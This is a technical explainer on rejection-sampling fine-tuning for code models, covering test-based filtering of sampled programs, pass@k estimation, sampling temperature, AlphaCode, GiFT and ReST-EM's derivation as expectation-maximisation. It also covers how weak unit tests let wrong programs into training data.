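# Training code models on their own test-verified programs: rejection sampling with unit tests

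## The method in outline and the terms it uses

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own output. For code, the model writes many candidate programs for a problem, a computer runs each one against unit tests, and the model then trains further on the programs that passed. Nobody has to write solutions by hand, and running the tests takes little compute. The method's main weakness is that a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

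### One round on one problem

Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) is a collection of 974 short Python exercises, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, introduced to measure how well language models write code. Crowdworkers supplied each exercise along with a solution and three tests. Task 11 asks for a function to "remove first and last occurrence of a given character from the string". Its tests are:

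```python
assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

Each line is a unit test, which calls the function on a fixed input and raises an error if the output differs from the expected one. The three lines together form the test suite for the problem, and a program passes the suite only if it passes all three tests.

Suppose a model receives the task's sentence and the function's name, but not the tests, and samples four candidate programs.

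```python
# Program A
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    i = s.find(ch)
    if i == -1:
        return s
    s = s[:i] + s[i+1:]
    j = s.rfind(ch)
    return s if j == -1 else s[:j] + s[j+1:]

# Program B
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "")

# Program C
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    return s.replace(ch, "", 1)

# Program D
def remove_Occ(ch, s):
    ...  # then exactly as in A
```

Program A removes the first occurrence, then the last, and passes. Program C removes only the first, so it returns "helo" on the first test and fails. Program D follows the same steps as A but takes the character before the string. The task's sentence doesn't specify the order of the arguments, but the tests give the string first, so D also fails.

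Program B wrongly deletes every occurrence of the character, but it passes because no test string contains the character more than twice. On "hellolloll", it returns "heoo" instead of "helollol".

The selection step adds A and B to the training set, each paired with the task, and discards C and D. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce A and B for this task, and similar code for similar tasks. Sampling, testing, selecting and fine-tuning make up one round. A real round covers hundreds or thousands of problems, and the next round samples from the newly trained model.

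B is a mistake that a real model made. Austin and colleagues found that every program their best model sampled for task 11 deleted all occurrences, and every one passed the tests. If they had fine-tuned on those samples, this task would have contributed only wrong programs.

### Sampling and fine-tuning

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words, word fragments and symbols that make up its text. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, a Google DeepMind paper on this kind of training, give the standard factorisation. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y = (y_1, y_2, \ldots)$, a model with parameters $\theta$ has

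$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. At each position the model computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y_t = i \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the first token has probability 0.98 at $T = 0.5$, 0.88 at $T = 1$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. Higher temperatures therefore make outputs more varied. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and repeated attempts at a problem give the same output.

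Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with desired outputs and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right].$$

An output of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a loss of $-\ln(0.36)$, about 1.02. Training pushes the three probabilities towards 1 and the loss towards 0. The outputs in $\mathcal{D}$ are usually written by people. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, they are programs that the model wrote and that passed the tests, but the loss is the same. It has no term for programs that failed, so C and D do not affect the update. Reinforcement learning from test results instead updates the model continually, with verdicts as reward, and failed programs also affect the update.

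### Measuring success with pass@k

The usual metric for code models is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes the tests. It dates from 2019, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still describes it as standard. The usual way of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). That paper also introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

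One could draw exactly $k$ programs per problem and record whether any passed, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n \geq k$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ programs, chosen from the $n$, that contain only failures. If fewer than $k$ programs failed, no such group exists and the estimate for that problem is 1. With $n = 10$, $c = 2$ and $k = 5$, there are 252 groups and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78.

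Estimating the chance of a single pass as $\hat p = c/n$ and plugging it into $1 - (1 - \hat p)^k$ underestimates pass@k on average for any $k$ above 1. In the same example it gives 0.67. This calculation amounts to drawing the $k$ programs with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one group. Chen and colleagues found that the gap had not fully closed even when $n$ was more than five times $k$. Their own formula is unbiased because any group of $k$ programs out of the $n$ is itself a set of $k$ independent samples. If a single sample passes with probability $p$, the whole group fails with probability $(1-p)^k$, and averaging over all the groups leaves that expected value unchanged while reducing the noise. They used $n = 200$ and $k$ up to 100 for their results.

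Pass@k counts passes. Program B would raise a model's score just as much as program A.

### What the name keeps from statistics

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a target distribution $f$ that is hard to sample directly. One chooses a proposal distribution $g$ that is easier to sample and a constant $M$ such that $f(y) \leq M g(y)$ for every $y$. One draws $y$ from $g$, accepts it with probability $f(y) / (M g(y))$, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted draws follow $f$ exactly, and each takes $M$ draws from $g$ on average.

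Filtering programs by tests fits this scheme better than the loose borrowing of the name might suggest. The proposal is the model's own distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Let $v(x,y)$ be the verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $a$ be the probability that a sampled program passes. The target is the model's distribution restricted to passing programs:

$$f(y) = \frac{v(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{a}.$$

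The ratio of target to proposal is $1/a$ for a passing program and 0 for a failing one, where $a$ is the probability that a sampled program passes. The maximum ratio is therefore $M = 1/a$, and the acceptance probability is 1 for every pass and 0 for every fail. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, each accepted program takes 200 samples on average, and a problem it never solves yields no training data. The filter does not change the relative frequencies of the passing programs. If the model writes one passing program nine times as often as another, the accepted set will hold about nine copies of the first for each copy of the second.

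The language-model usage differs from the statistical one in other respects. It covers the fine-tuning that follows, which has no counterpart in statistics. Trainers also tend to draw a fixed number of programs per problem and then drop duplicates or cap the number they keep, so the training set is no longer an exact sample from $f$. For chat models, the filter is usually a reward model, a network trained to score answers, and the trainer keeps the highest-scoring answers, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert distinguishes this from best-of-N sampling, which also generates and scores many answers but returns the best one to the user and does not change the model.

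Some authors use "rejection sampling" to mean only the filtering step, regardless of which programs it keeps. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a step that keeps only programs that *fail* their tests, which human annotators then comment on.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A program is correct if it does what the problem asks on every valid input. A test suite checks only a handful of inputs, and it can pass an incorrect program or fail a correct one. Much of the literature blurs the difference between being correct and passing the tests. Chen and colleagues, for instance, count a program as functionally correct if it passes a set of unit tests. The table gives the four possible outcomes, the program from task 11 that illustrates each, and invented counts for 1,000 programs sampled on a harder problem.

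| | Test suite accepts | Test suite rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | True positive (A): 95 | False negative (D): 5 |
| Program is wrong | False positive (B): 90 | True negative (C): 810 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Here it is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct. Of the 185 programs that pass, 95 are correct, so precision is 51% and the other 49% of the training set is wrong code. A low false positive rate can still let in this much wrong code because, on a problem this hard, wrong programs outnumber correct ones nine to one.

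Both kinds of error occur in well-known problem sets. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a false positive from HumanEval, where the task is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which does not preserve the order, but it still passes all the original tests. False negatives often start with a vague description. If the description doesn't say whether inputs can be negative, for example, or how the function should handle an exception, a program that handles the case sensibly but differently from the tests will fail.

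### Who supplies the problems, the programs and the tests

When a model is said to "teach itself" to program, the problems, the programs and the tests may each come from the model or from elsewhere. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model always generates the programs. Singh and colleagues had the model generate only the programs, and took the problems and tests from the introductory part of an existing collection called APPS.

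*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) has the model write the problems, the tests and the solutions. Each problem is a programming puzzle, a short function that returns True for a right answer. One puzzle asks for an integer `c` such that `c + 50000 == 174653`, and a program that returns `174653 - 50000` solves it. A Python interpreter runs the check. Because the check *is* the problem, any answer that passes is right by definition, so a wrong program cannot pass as program B did. However, a puzzle can be valid and still teach the model nothing, so the researchers discarded puzzles with trivial solutions, such as small constants.

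They also fine-tuned small GPT-Neo models on puzzles and solutions written by Codex, a much stronger model. This is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a different and usually stronger one. Any gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge as well as from the filter.

The Codex paper describes another closely related method. To build a version called Codex-S, Chen and colleagues gathered problems from programming contests and open-source projects, sampled 100 programs for each, and dropped every problem for which none passed the tests. They then trained on the existing reference solutions rather than the sampled programs, which they used only to filter the problems.

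### Origins and names

The loop predates its use on code. Singh and colleagues trace it to expert iteration, a 2017 method in which a search procedure finds better outputs than the model would produce alone, and the model is then trained to imitate them. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied a similar loop to written reasoning. A model works through questions step by step and is then fine-tuned on the reasoning that reached correct answers. The starting model must already do better than chance, and GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic. In the same year, Haluptzok and colleagues used a Python interpreter to check self-written puzzles. Singh and colleagues followed in 2023 with ReST-EM, which alternates a "generate" step (sample and filter) with an "improve" step (fine-tune). They showed that this is a form of expectation-maximisation, a classical statistical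 algorithm. In each round, they restarted fine-tuning from the original base model.

The method and its variants have several names. "Rejection-sampling fine-tuning" (RFT) first referred to a single round on school mathematics problems, while ReST-EM repeats the round several times. The repeated version is often called "expert iteration" or "self-training", and *Dr. Boot* (2025) uses "bootstrapping" for a loop of this kind on MBPP, with one of each problem's three tests in the prompt. Iterative maximum likelihood and reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) alternate the same two steps over small batches of problems instead of the whole training set.

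## Sampling many candidate programs

A problem adds nothing to the training set unless at least one sampled program passes its tests, so trainers sample each problem many times. Suppose one sample passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ samples then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one pass, or coverage, is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each sample passes the tests with probability $p = 0.02$, the chance that at least one of 64 samples passes is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. If $p = 0.001$, the chance is only about 6%. Reaching 95% takes about 150 samples in the first case and about 3,000 in the second, or roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

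In real problem sets, $p$ varies widely from problem to problem. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from their 12-billion-parameter Codex model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 64 samples, at least one is almost certain to pass on each of the first two problems, and the chance on the third is 27%.

Across a whole problem set, the share of problems solved keeps rising as more programs are sampled, but slowly. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests. Its largest model could submit ten programs per problem, chosen from a much larger pool of samples. It solved 16.9% of the validation problems with a pool of 1,000, 23.9% with 10,000, 28.2% with 100,000 and 31.8% with a million. The coverage formula gives this kind of curve if the problems' success rates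 per sample span many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase in samples brings some problems with a tenth of the success rate within reach.

### Choosing the temperature

A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, but each one is usually less likely to be right. A toy example shows both effects. Suppose a program consists of five choices between the earlier pair of tokens, where the likelier token has probability 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.88 at temperature 1. On an easy problem, the right program uses the likelier token all five times. On a hard problem, it needs the less likely token at one particular position.

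| Chance of a right program | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, 1 sample | 91% | 53% |
| Hard problem, 1 sample | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Average of the two, 1 sample | 46% | 30% |
| Hard problem, 64 samples | 66% | 99% |
| Average of the two, 64 samples | 83% | over 99% |

With one sample, the lower temperature does better because it rarely gets the easy problem wrong. With 64 samples, both temperatures almost always solve the easy problem, so the difference comes from the hard one, where the lower temperature keeps producing the same wrong program. The best temperature therefore rises with the number of samples, but only up to a point, because real programs have hundreds of tokens and one bad token can break a program.

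Experiments show the same pattern as the toy case. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Haluptzok and colleagues tried temperatures in steps of 0.2 on three sizes of GPT-Neo, and 0.8 again gave the best pass@100. In the AlphaCode experiments, Li and colleagues also found that higher temperatures work better for larger samples, though solve rates changed little over a wide range of temperatures.

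All these sweeps measured how many test problems the samples solved. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one sample passes, but in a training set, a second passing program that works differently from the first may also teach the model something. The temperature with the best coverage is a sensible starting point for collecting training data, though these sweeps do not establish that it is the best one.

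### Published settings

Fine-tuning studies have usually sampled dozens of programs per problem, at high temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Singh and colleagues drew 64 programs per coding problem at temperature 0.7, sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens at each position. Haluptzok and colleagues made 128 attempts at each puzzle at temperature 0.9. In *GiFT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) drew 60 programs per problem at temperature 1.0, for both their own method and the ordinary rejection sampling they compared it with.

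Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the program, so each sample takes far more compute. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an NVIDIA model of this type with reinforcement learning from test results. At each update, they drew 16 responses per contest problem, each up to 118,000 tokens long. They had raised the number to 16 to catch the rare passes on very hard problems. For tasks in which the model edits a whole code repository over many steps, they drew 64.

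| Work | Purpose of the samples | Samples per problem | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AlphaCode | Contest submissions | Up to 1,000,000 | 0.25, after special training |
| Haluptzok and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 128 | 0.9 |
| Singh and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 64 per round | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues, GiFT | Fine-tuning | 60 per round | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, contest problems | Reinforcement learning | 16 per update | 1.0 in the stages just before and after |

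The last row isn't directly comparable with the fine-tuning rows, because reinforcement learning can draw another 16 samples for the same problem from an updated model.

AlphaCode's sampling temperature looks low only because of how Li and colleagues trained the model. During fine-tuning, they divided the logits by 0.2 before the softmax, a technique called tempering. The model learned to fit the data with its logits scaled up fivefold, so sampling at a temperature of 1 would make its outputs far more random than the data. For models trained with tempering alone, they sampled at 0.12, equivalent to 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 on the usual scale. The final models were trained with a further change to the objective and worked best at 0.25, which the team considered relatively high.

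### AlphaCode: a million samples per problem

AlphaCode used its samples to enter contests and did not train on them. It still shows the effect of sampling far more programs than usual, and its filter works the same way as the one in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Besides using temperature, Li and colleagues varied the samples by generating half the programs in Python and half in C++, and by putting random tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. Each problem in the training data came with a difficulty rating and with tags for methods it might need, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming). A new contest problem has neither, so for each sample they randomly picked tags from the 50 most common and a rating between 800 and 3500.

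The tags changed which algorithms the model wrote. One problem gives a prime number $P$ and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide it. A program can search for them, or it can answer 2 and $P - 1$, which both leave 1. In runs of 2,048 samples, the model solved this problem 29 times with the tag "number theory" and 9 times with "brute force".

In a test with the one-billion-parameter model and 1,024 samples per problem, random tags worked about as well as correct ones, provided that they varied from sample to sample. Correct tags gave a solve rate of 13.3%, fresh random tags for every sample gave 13.5%, and one random set reused for all samples of a problem gave 11.9%.

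The system then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, usually one or two, and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the samples. On about 10% of problems, no sample passed, even with a million attempts. The largest model found at least one passing program for 92% of problems, and on average 0.73% of its samples passed, or about 7,300 per million. Most problems with passing programs still went unsolved, because the full hidden tests are much harder to pass than the examples.

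To choose ten submissions from thousands of surviving programs, Li and colleagues grouped the programs by behaviour. They trained a second model to write new test inputs, ran the programs on them, and put those with identical outputs in the same cluster. This needs no expected outputs, and even invalid inputs can help separate programs. The system then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, on the reasoning that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones can fail in many different ways. With a million samples, clustering raised the largest model's solve rate from 31.8% to 34.2%.

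Clustering can reveal disagreements that the original tests miss. In task 11, programs A and B both pass the tests, but the input "hellolloll" would put them in different clusters. The outputs alone would not show which cluster was right. The larger cluster can be wrong, and it would have been for task 11 because Austin and colleagues' best model made B's mistake every time.

In simulated contests on the Codeforces platform, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Newer models do much better with far fewer samples. Yang and colleagues generated at most 1,000 programs for each of the 12 problems in the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, and solved 10.

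### What more samples do not fix

Independent samples can still be near-copies of each other. If a model is much more likely to generate one solution than any other, drawing more samples mostly produces more versions of it, with different variable names or spacing. Training can make this worse. In the GiFT experiments, Li and colleagues measured how similar a model's programs for the same problem were using BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences. Under ordinary rejection sampling, the programs became more similar from the second round to the third.

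Easy problems also supply most of the passing programs. On the three Codex examples above, 64 samples per problem would yield on average about 58 passes for the first problem, 11 for the second and 0.3 for the third, so the easiest problem would supply 84% of the training data. Pass rates also differ between problem sets. In the first round of the GiFT experiments, 54% of programs passed on MBPP problems and 3% on the interview-level problems of APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. Because of this imbalance, Singh and colleagues capped the number of programs they kept per problem. A cap makes the data more even, but it doesn't add passing programs for the hardest problems.

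Problems with no passing sample drop out of the training set, which leaves fewer examples of the kinds of problems the model tends to fail. Singh and colleagues also ran their method on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and had a correct solution for only about 5,000. Haluptzok and colleagues found that the puzzles left after checking were shorter than those in an unchecked set from the same model, because longer puzzles more often went unsolved.

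Sampling more from the same model may also be a worse use of compute than another round of training. On MATH, Singh and colleagues got 40.3% accuracy by drawing three times the usual number of solutions and fine-tuning once. With the usual number per round, they got 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. These differences are small and come from mathematics rather than code. On the APPS coding problems, a second round made results worse, which they attribute to overfitting on a smaller set of problems.

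### Varying the problem description

AlphaCode got more varied samples by putting random tags in the prompt. GiFT (Gibbs Fine-Tuning) rewords the problem description instead. Li and colleagues argue that a task can be described in many ways, and that each wording makes some solutions likely and others rare. Sampling from many wordings should therefore cover more of the valid programs.

The method has the model write three programs from the original description. It picks one that passes the tests and asks the model to describe what that program does. The new description becomes the prompt for the next three programs. If all three fail, the method reuses the program from the previous step. After 20 steps, it selects up to eight passing programs per problem, favouring those to which the model assigns lower probability. For fine-tuning, it pairs these programs with the original description rather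 than the generated ones.

The name comes from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that draws from a joint distribution of two variables by repeatedly sampling each one given the other. Here the variables are the description $d$ and the program $c$. Ordinary rejection sampling draws from $P(c \mid d_0)$ for one fixed description $d_0$, while GiFT approximates

$$P(c) = \sum_d P(c \mid d)\,P(d).$$

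Li and colleagues support the idea with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \mathbb{E}_d[\mathrm{Var}(c \mid d)] + \mathrm{Var}_d(\mathbb{E}[c \mid d]).$$

The last term cannot be negative, so programs pooled over many descriptions vary at least as much as programs from a single description do *on average*. This doesn't guarantee an improvement over $d_0$, which may already produce unusually varied programs, so the experiments are needed to check whether pooling helps.

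Li and colleagues report that GiFT outperforms ordinary rejection sampling, mostly on hard problems. With two models of about seven billion parameters, the gains were 1.2% on MBPP+, 2.3% on CodeInsight (tasks from Stack Overflow) and 9.8% on APPS+. They suggest that variety helps more on harder problems because the model's outputs are more concentrated there. In the main comparison, GiFT had a larger pool because it could also select from the programs produced by ordinary rejection sampling, but they report that it still did better without them.

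Asking the model to reword the description directly is simpler but works less well. The reworded versions often contained mistakes or lost information, and the pass rate on MBPP problems fell from 54% to 25%. Describing a program that has already passed the tests is safer because the description is based on working code, but it requires an extra generation step for each new description.

### What sampling and testing cost

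The same compute can produce many samples from a small model or fewer from a large one. Li and colleagues compared AlphaCode models at equal sampling compute and found that small models did better when compute was limited, since each sample takes less of it. As compute increased, larger models overtook them by producing better samples. Model size can matter little when there are few samples. With 1,000 samples per problem, the two largest models, with 9 and 41 billion parameters, both solved 16.9% of problems. With a million, they solved 30.1% and 31.8%. Training of the larger model stopped early, which probably narrowed the gap.

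This comparison has limited use for a model that trains on its own programs, since the sampler is the model being trained. Distillation allows a choice of sampler, because the programs can come from a model of any size.

Faster sampling helps models of every size. AlphaCode's one-billion-parameter model used multi-query attention, which stores less data for each token already processed. It produced 4.74 samples per second on one Google TPU chip, compared with 0.37 for the standard design, and the solve rate was about the same. At that speed, a million samples for one problem take about 59 hours on one chip instead of a month.

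Running the tests takes almost no compute for a short exercise with three assertions, but contest problems can have large test suites and slow programs. Yang and colleagues ran 2,048 programs per training step, 16 for each of 128 problems, and checking them took 427.2 seconds on 384 processor cores, or up to 80 core-seconds per program. At the same speed, checking 64 programs for each of the roughly 3,500 problems in their training set would take about 13 hours per round on all 384 cores.

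The programs also need isolation and time limits, since untested code may loop forever or damage the machine. Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox that blocked almost all network access, and Haluptzok and colleagues stopped each puzzle attempt after one second. A time limit saves compute, but it also fails correct programs that run too slowly.

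## Selecting the programs that pass and training on them

The simplest way to build the training set is to keep every program that passes the tests. Most published methods also remove duplicates, limit how many programs each problem contributes, or leave out some problems. These rules matter because fine-tuning treats every program in the set as an equally good example.

### From a test run to a verdict

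Rejection sampling scores a program 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails to compile, crashes, exceeds the time limit or returns a wrong output. Details of the test environment can therefore decide which programs enter the training set. A sandbox that blocks the network or lacks a library fails every program that needs it, even a correct one. A time limit favours fast programs, which can be deliberate. Haluptzok and colleagues, for example, wanted solutions that were efficient as well as correct. On an overloaded machine, however, the same limit also rejects programs that would normally finish in time.

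Reinforcement learning can use more of this information. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) set the reward at −1.0 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails a test and +1.0 for one that passes them all. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a reward of $-0.3 + 1.3f$, where $f$ is the share of tests passed. If an error came from an identifiable line, *RLTF* also applied a penalty to that line's tokens alone. For errors with no identifiable line, such as timeouts, the penalty covered the whole program.

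Rejection sampling could also give partial credit, for example by accepting programs that pass 80% of the tests. This would produce more training data on hard problems and tolerate an occasional faulty test, but it would also accept many programs that the tests had already shown to be wrong. For example, if a problem asks whether a number is prime and half of the tests expect `True`, a program that always returns `True` passes half the tests. The *RLTF* formula gives this program 0.35 and a fully passing program 1, so the correct program still has more influence on training. Fine-tuning would give the two programs equal weight if both were accepted.

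Singh and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. ReST, the earlier method they adapted, works with graded rewards and raises its acceptance threshold over successive fine-tuning steps. With only 0 and 1 as rewards, raising the threshold between them doesn't change which programs are accepted. Requiring a program to pass every test also means that a single test with a wrong expected output can reject every correct program for a problem.

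### Duplicates, caps and pass bands

Comparing programs as plain text misses many near-copies. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, trained models to solve maths word problems by writing short Python programs. They identified duplicates by comparing syntax trees, which ignore spacing and comments. They also excluded programs longer than the reference solution, because a model can pad a program with steps such as `x = x * 1.0`. In preliminary experiments, results became much worse when these trivial variants stayed in the training set. An ordinary syntax tree still contains variable names, so the comparison can miss a copy with renamed variables, and the length limit also excludes correct programs that need more steps than the reference.

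To limit how many passing programs came from easy problems, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 per problem. On the three Codex problems discussed earlier, with 64 samples each, this cap would cut the easiest problem's share of the training data from 84% to about half and raise the hardest problem's share from 0.5% to just under 2%.

A cap also requires a way to choose among the passing programs. Haluptzok and colleagues kept up to eight distinct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest when there were more. Choosing short programs guards against padding, but with ordinary unit tests it can also favour programs that skip cases the tests don't cover. In task 11, the wrong program B has a one-line body and the correct program A has six lines, so this rule would choose B before A. This problem doesn't arise with the puzzles, because a wrong answer cannot pass.

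A pass band keeps only the problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Rejection sampling already drops problems with no passes, so the band mainly removes easy ones. If every sample for a problem passes, the model trains on its own unfiltered output. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) applies a band before reinforcement learning by dropping problems whose sampled rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold. With 0/1 verdicts and a pass rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A threshold of 0.3, for example, would keep problems with pass rates between 10% and 90%.

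Selecting problems whose pass rate falls within a band is unreliable with few samples per problem. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight of eight samples pass with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, and a rule that drops fully solved problems would then drop it. With 64 samples, the probability falls to 4%. A band can also favour problems with vague descriptions. If correct programs handle an unspecified case in different ways and the tests accept only one of those ways, an easy problem can look moderately hard.

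### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, puts these steps into a loop:

```text
model = base model
repeat for each round:
    Generate: sample N programs per training problem from model
              set r(x, y) = 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail
    Improve:  start again from the base model
              fine-tune to maximise the average of r(x, y) * log p(y | x)
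              stop when the reward on held-out problems stops rising
    model = the fine-tuned model
```

The prompt contains a few worked examples followed by the problem, and the loss covers only the program's tokens. A failed program has $r = 0$, so its term in the average is zero.

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation-maximisation (EM), a method for fitting models with a hidden variable. Here the hidden variable is the program, and the event to make more likely is a pass. For a problem $x$, a sampled program passes with probability

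$$a(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The sum runs over all possible programs, so nobody can compute it. EM instead raises a lower bound on its logarithm. For any distribution $q$ over passing programs, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log a(\theta) \;\geq\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \;=\; L(\theta, q).$$

The E-step holds the current parameters $\theta_t$ fixed and looks for the best $q$. Define

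$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\, p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}{a(\theta_t)}.$$

Substituting this into the bound gives $L(\theta_t, q) = \log a(\theta_t) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal, so the best choice is $q = q^*$, which makes the bound exact. Accepted samples follow $q^*$, which is proportional to $r(x,y)\,p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$, so sampling and filtering carry out the E-step.

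The M-step holds $q^*$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the bound. The terms without $\theta$ drop out, which leaves

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_y q^*(y \mid x) \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the accepted programs. *BRiTE* (2025) uses the name "rejection sampling EM" for expectation-maximization (EM) in which rejection sampling approximates the E-step.

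The two steps together give

$$\log a(\theta_{t+1}) \geq L(\theta_{t+1}, q^*) \geq L(\theta_t, q^*) = \log a(\theta_t),$$

so the pass probability cannot fall from one round to the next. This guarantee assumes exact updates, whereas real training uses a finite sample and stops early. It also applies only to the training problems, which is why a second round on APPS could still lower the scores on test problems.

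The derivation gives another reason for capping the programs per problem. With many problems, exact EM maximises the average of $\log a$ over them and gives each problem the same total weight in the M-step. An uncapped training set instead weights each problem by its pass rate. A cap brings the weights closer to equal, at least among problems with enough passes to reach the cap.

### What selection changes and what it preserves

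Suppose that, for one problem, a model writes one correct program with probability 0.10, another with probability 0.02, and wrong programs the rest of the time. If all correct programs pass the tests and all wrong ones fail, a sample passes with probability 0.12.

| | Model before training | Accepted samples | One copy of each accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct program | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
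| Second correct program | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Wrong programs | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model writes one correct program 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and no other correct programs. Selecting the programs that pass divides both probabilities by 0.12, so the first remains five times as common as the second. A third correct program that the model never writes stays at zero. The second may also be missing from the selected programs by chance, since 64 samples all miss it with probability $0.98^{64}$, or about 27%. Fine-tuning on the first program alone would then tend to make the second rarer.

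Removing duplicates changes the ratio to one to one if both programs appear among the samples. Ni and colleagues compared two losses that differ similarly. One gave every saved solution equal weight, and the other weighted each solution by its current probability, which would restore the 0.83 and 0.17 in this example. Equal weighting raised pass@100 the most. The probability-weighted loss barely improved on training with a single reference solution. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the most likely solution gets the largest update and becomes even more likely. The comparison used maths problems and a 125-million-parameter model, so it is only weak evidence about larger code models.

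The table describes the training data for one problem. The trained model will not match that data exactly, and it uses the same parameters for every problem. Training on solved problems can therefore make a correct program more likely on a problem that had no passing samples, which selection alone cannot do.

### How the update compares with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards maximises the pass probability $a(\theta)$ directly. Because $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

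$$\nabla_\theta\, a(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is a policy gradient with no baseline, a baseline being a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses programs from the fixed model $\theta_t$, and the gradient of its objective is

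$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The two expressions are identical when $\theta = \theta_t$, so the first step of fine-tuning is a policy-gradient step if training starts from the model that generated the samples and keeps them at their original frequencies. In ReST-EM this holds only in the first round, because later rounds start from the base model but use samples from a fine-tuned one.

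After the first training step, reinforcement learning draws new programs or reweights the old ones to match the changed model, while rejection sampling keeps training on the same programs. Singh and colleagues argue that separating sampling from training in this way makes rejection sampling easier to scale to large models.

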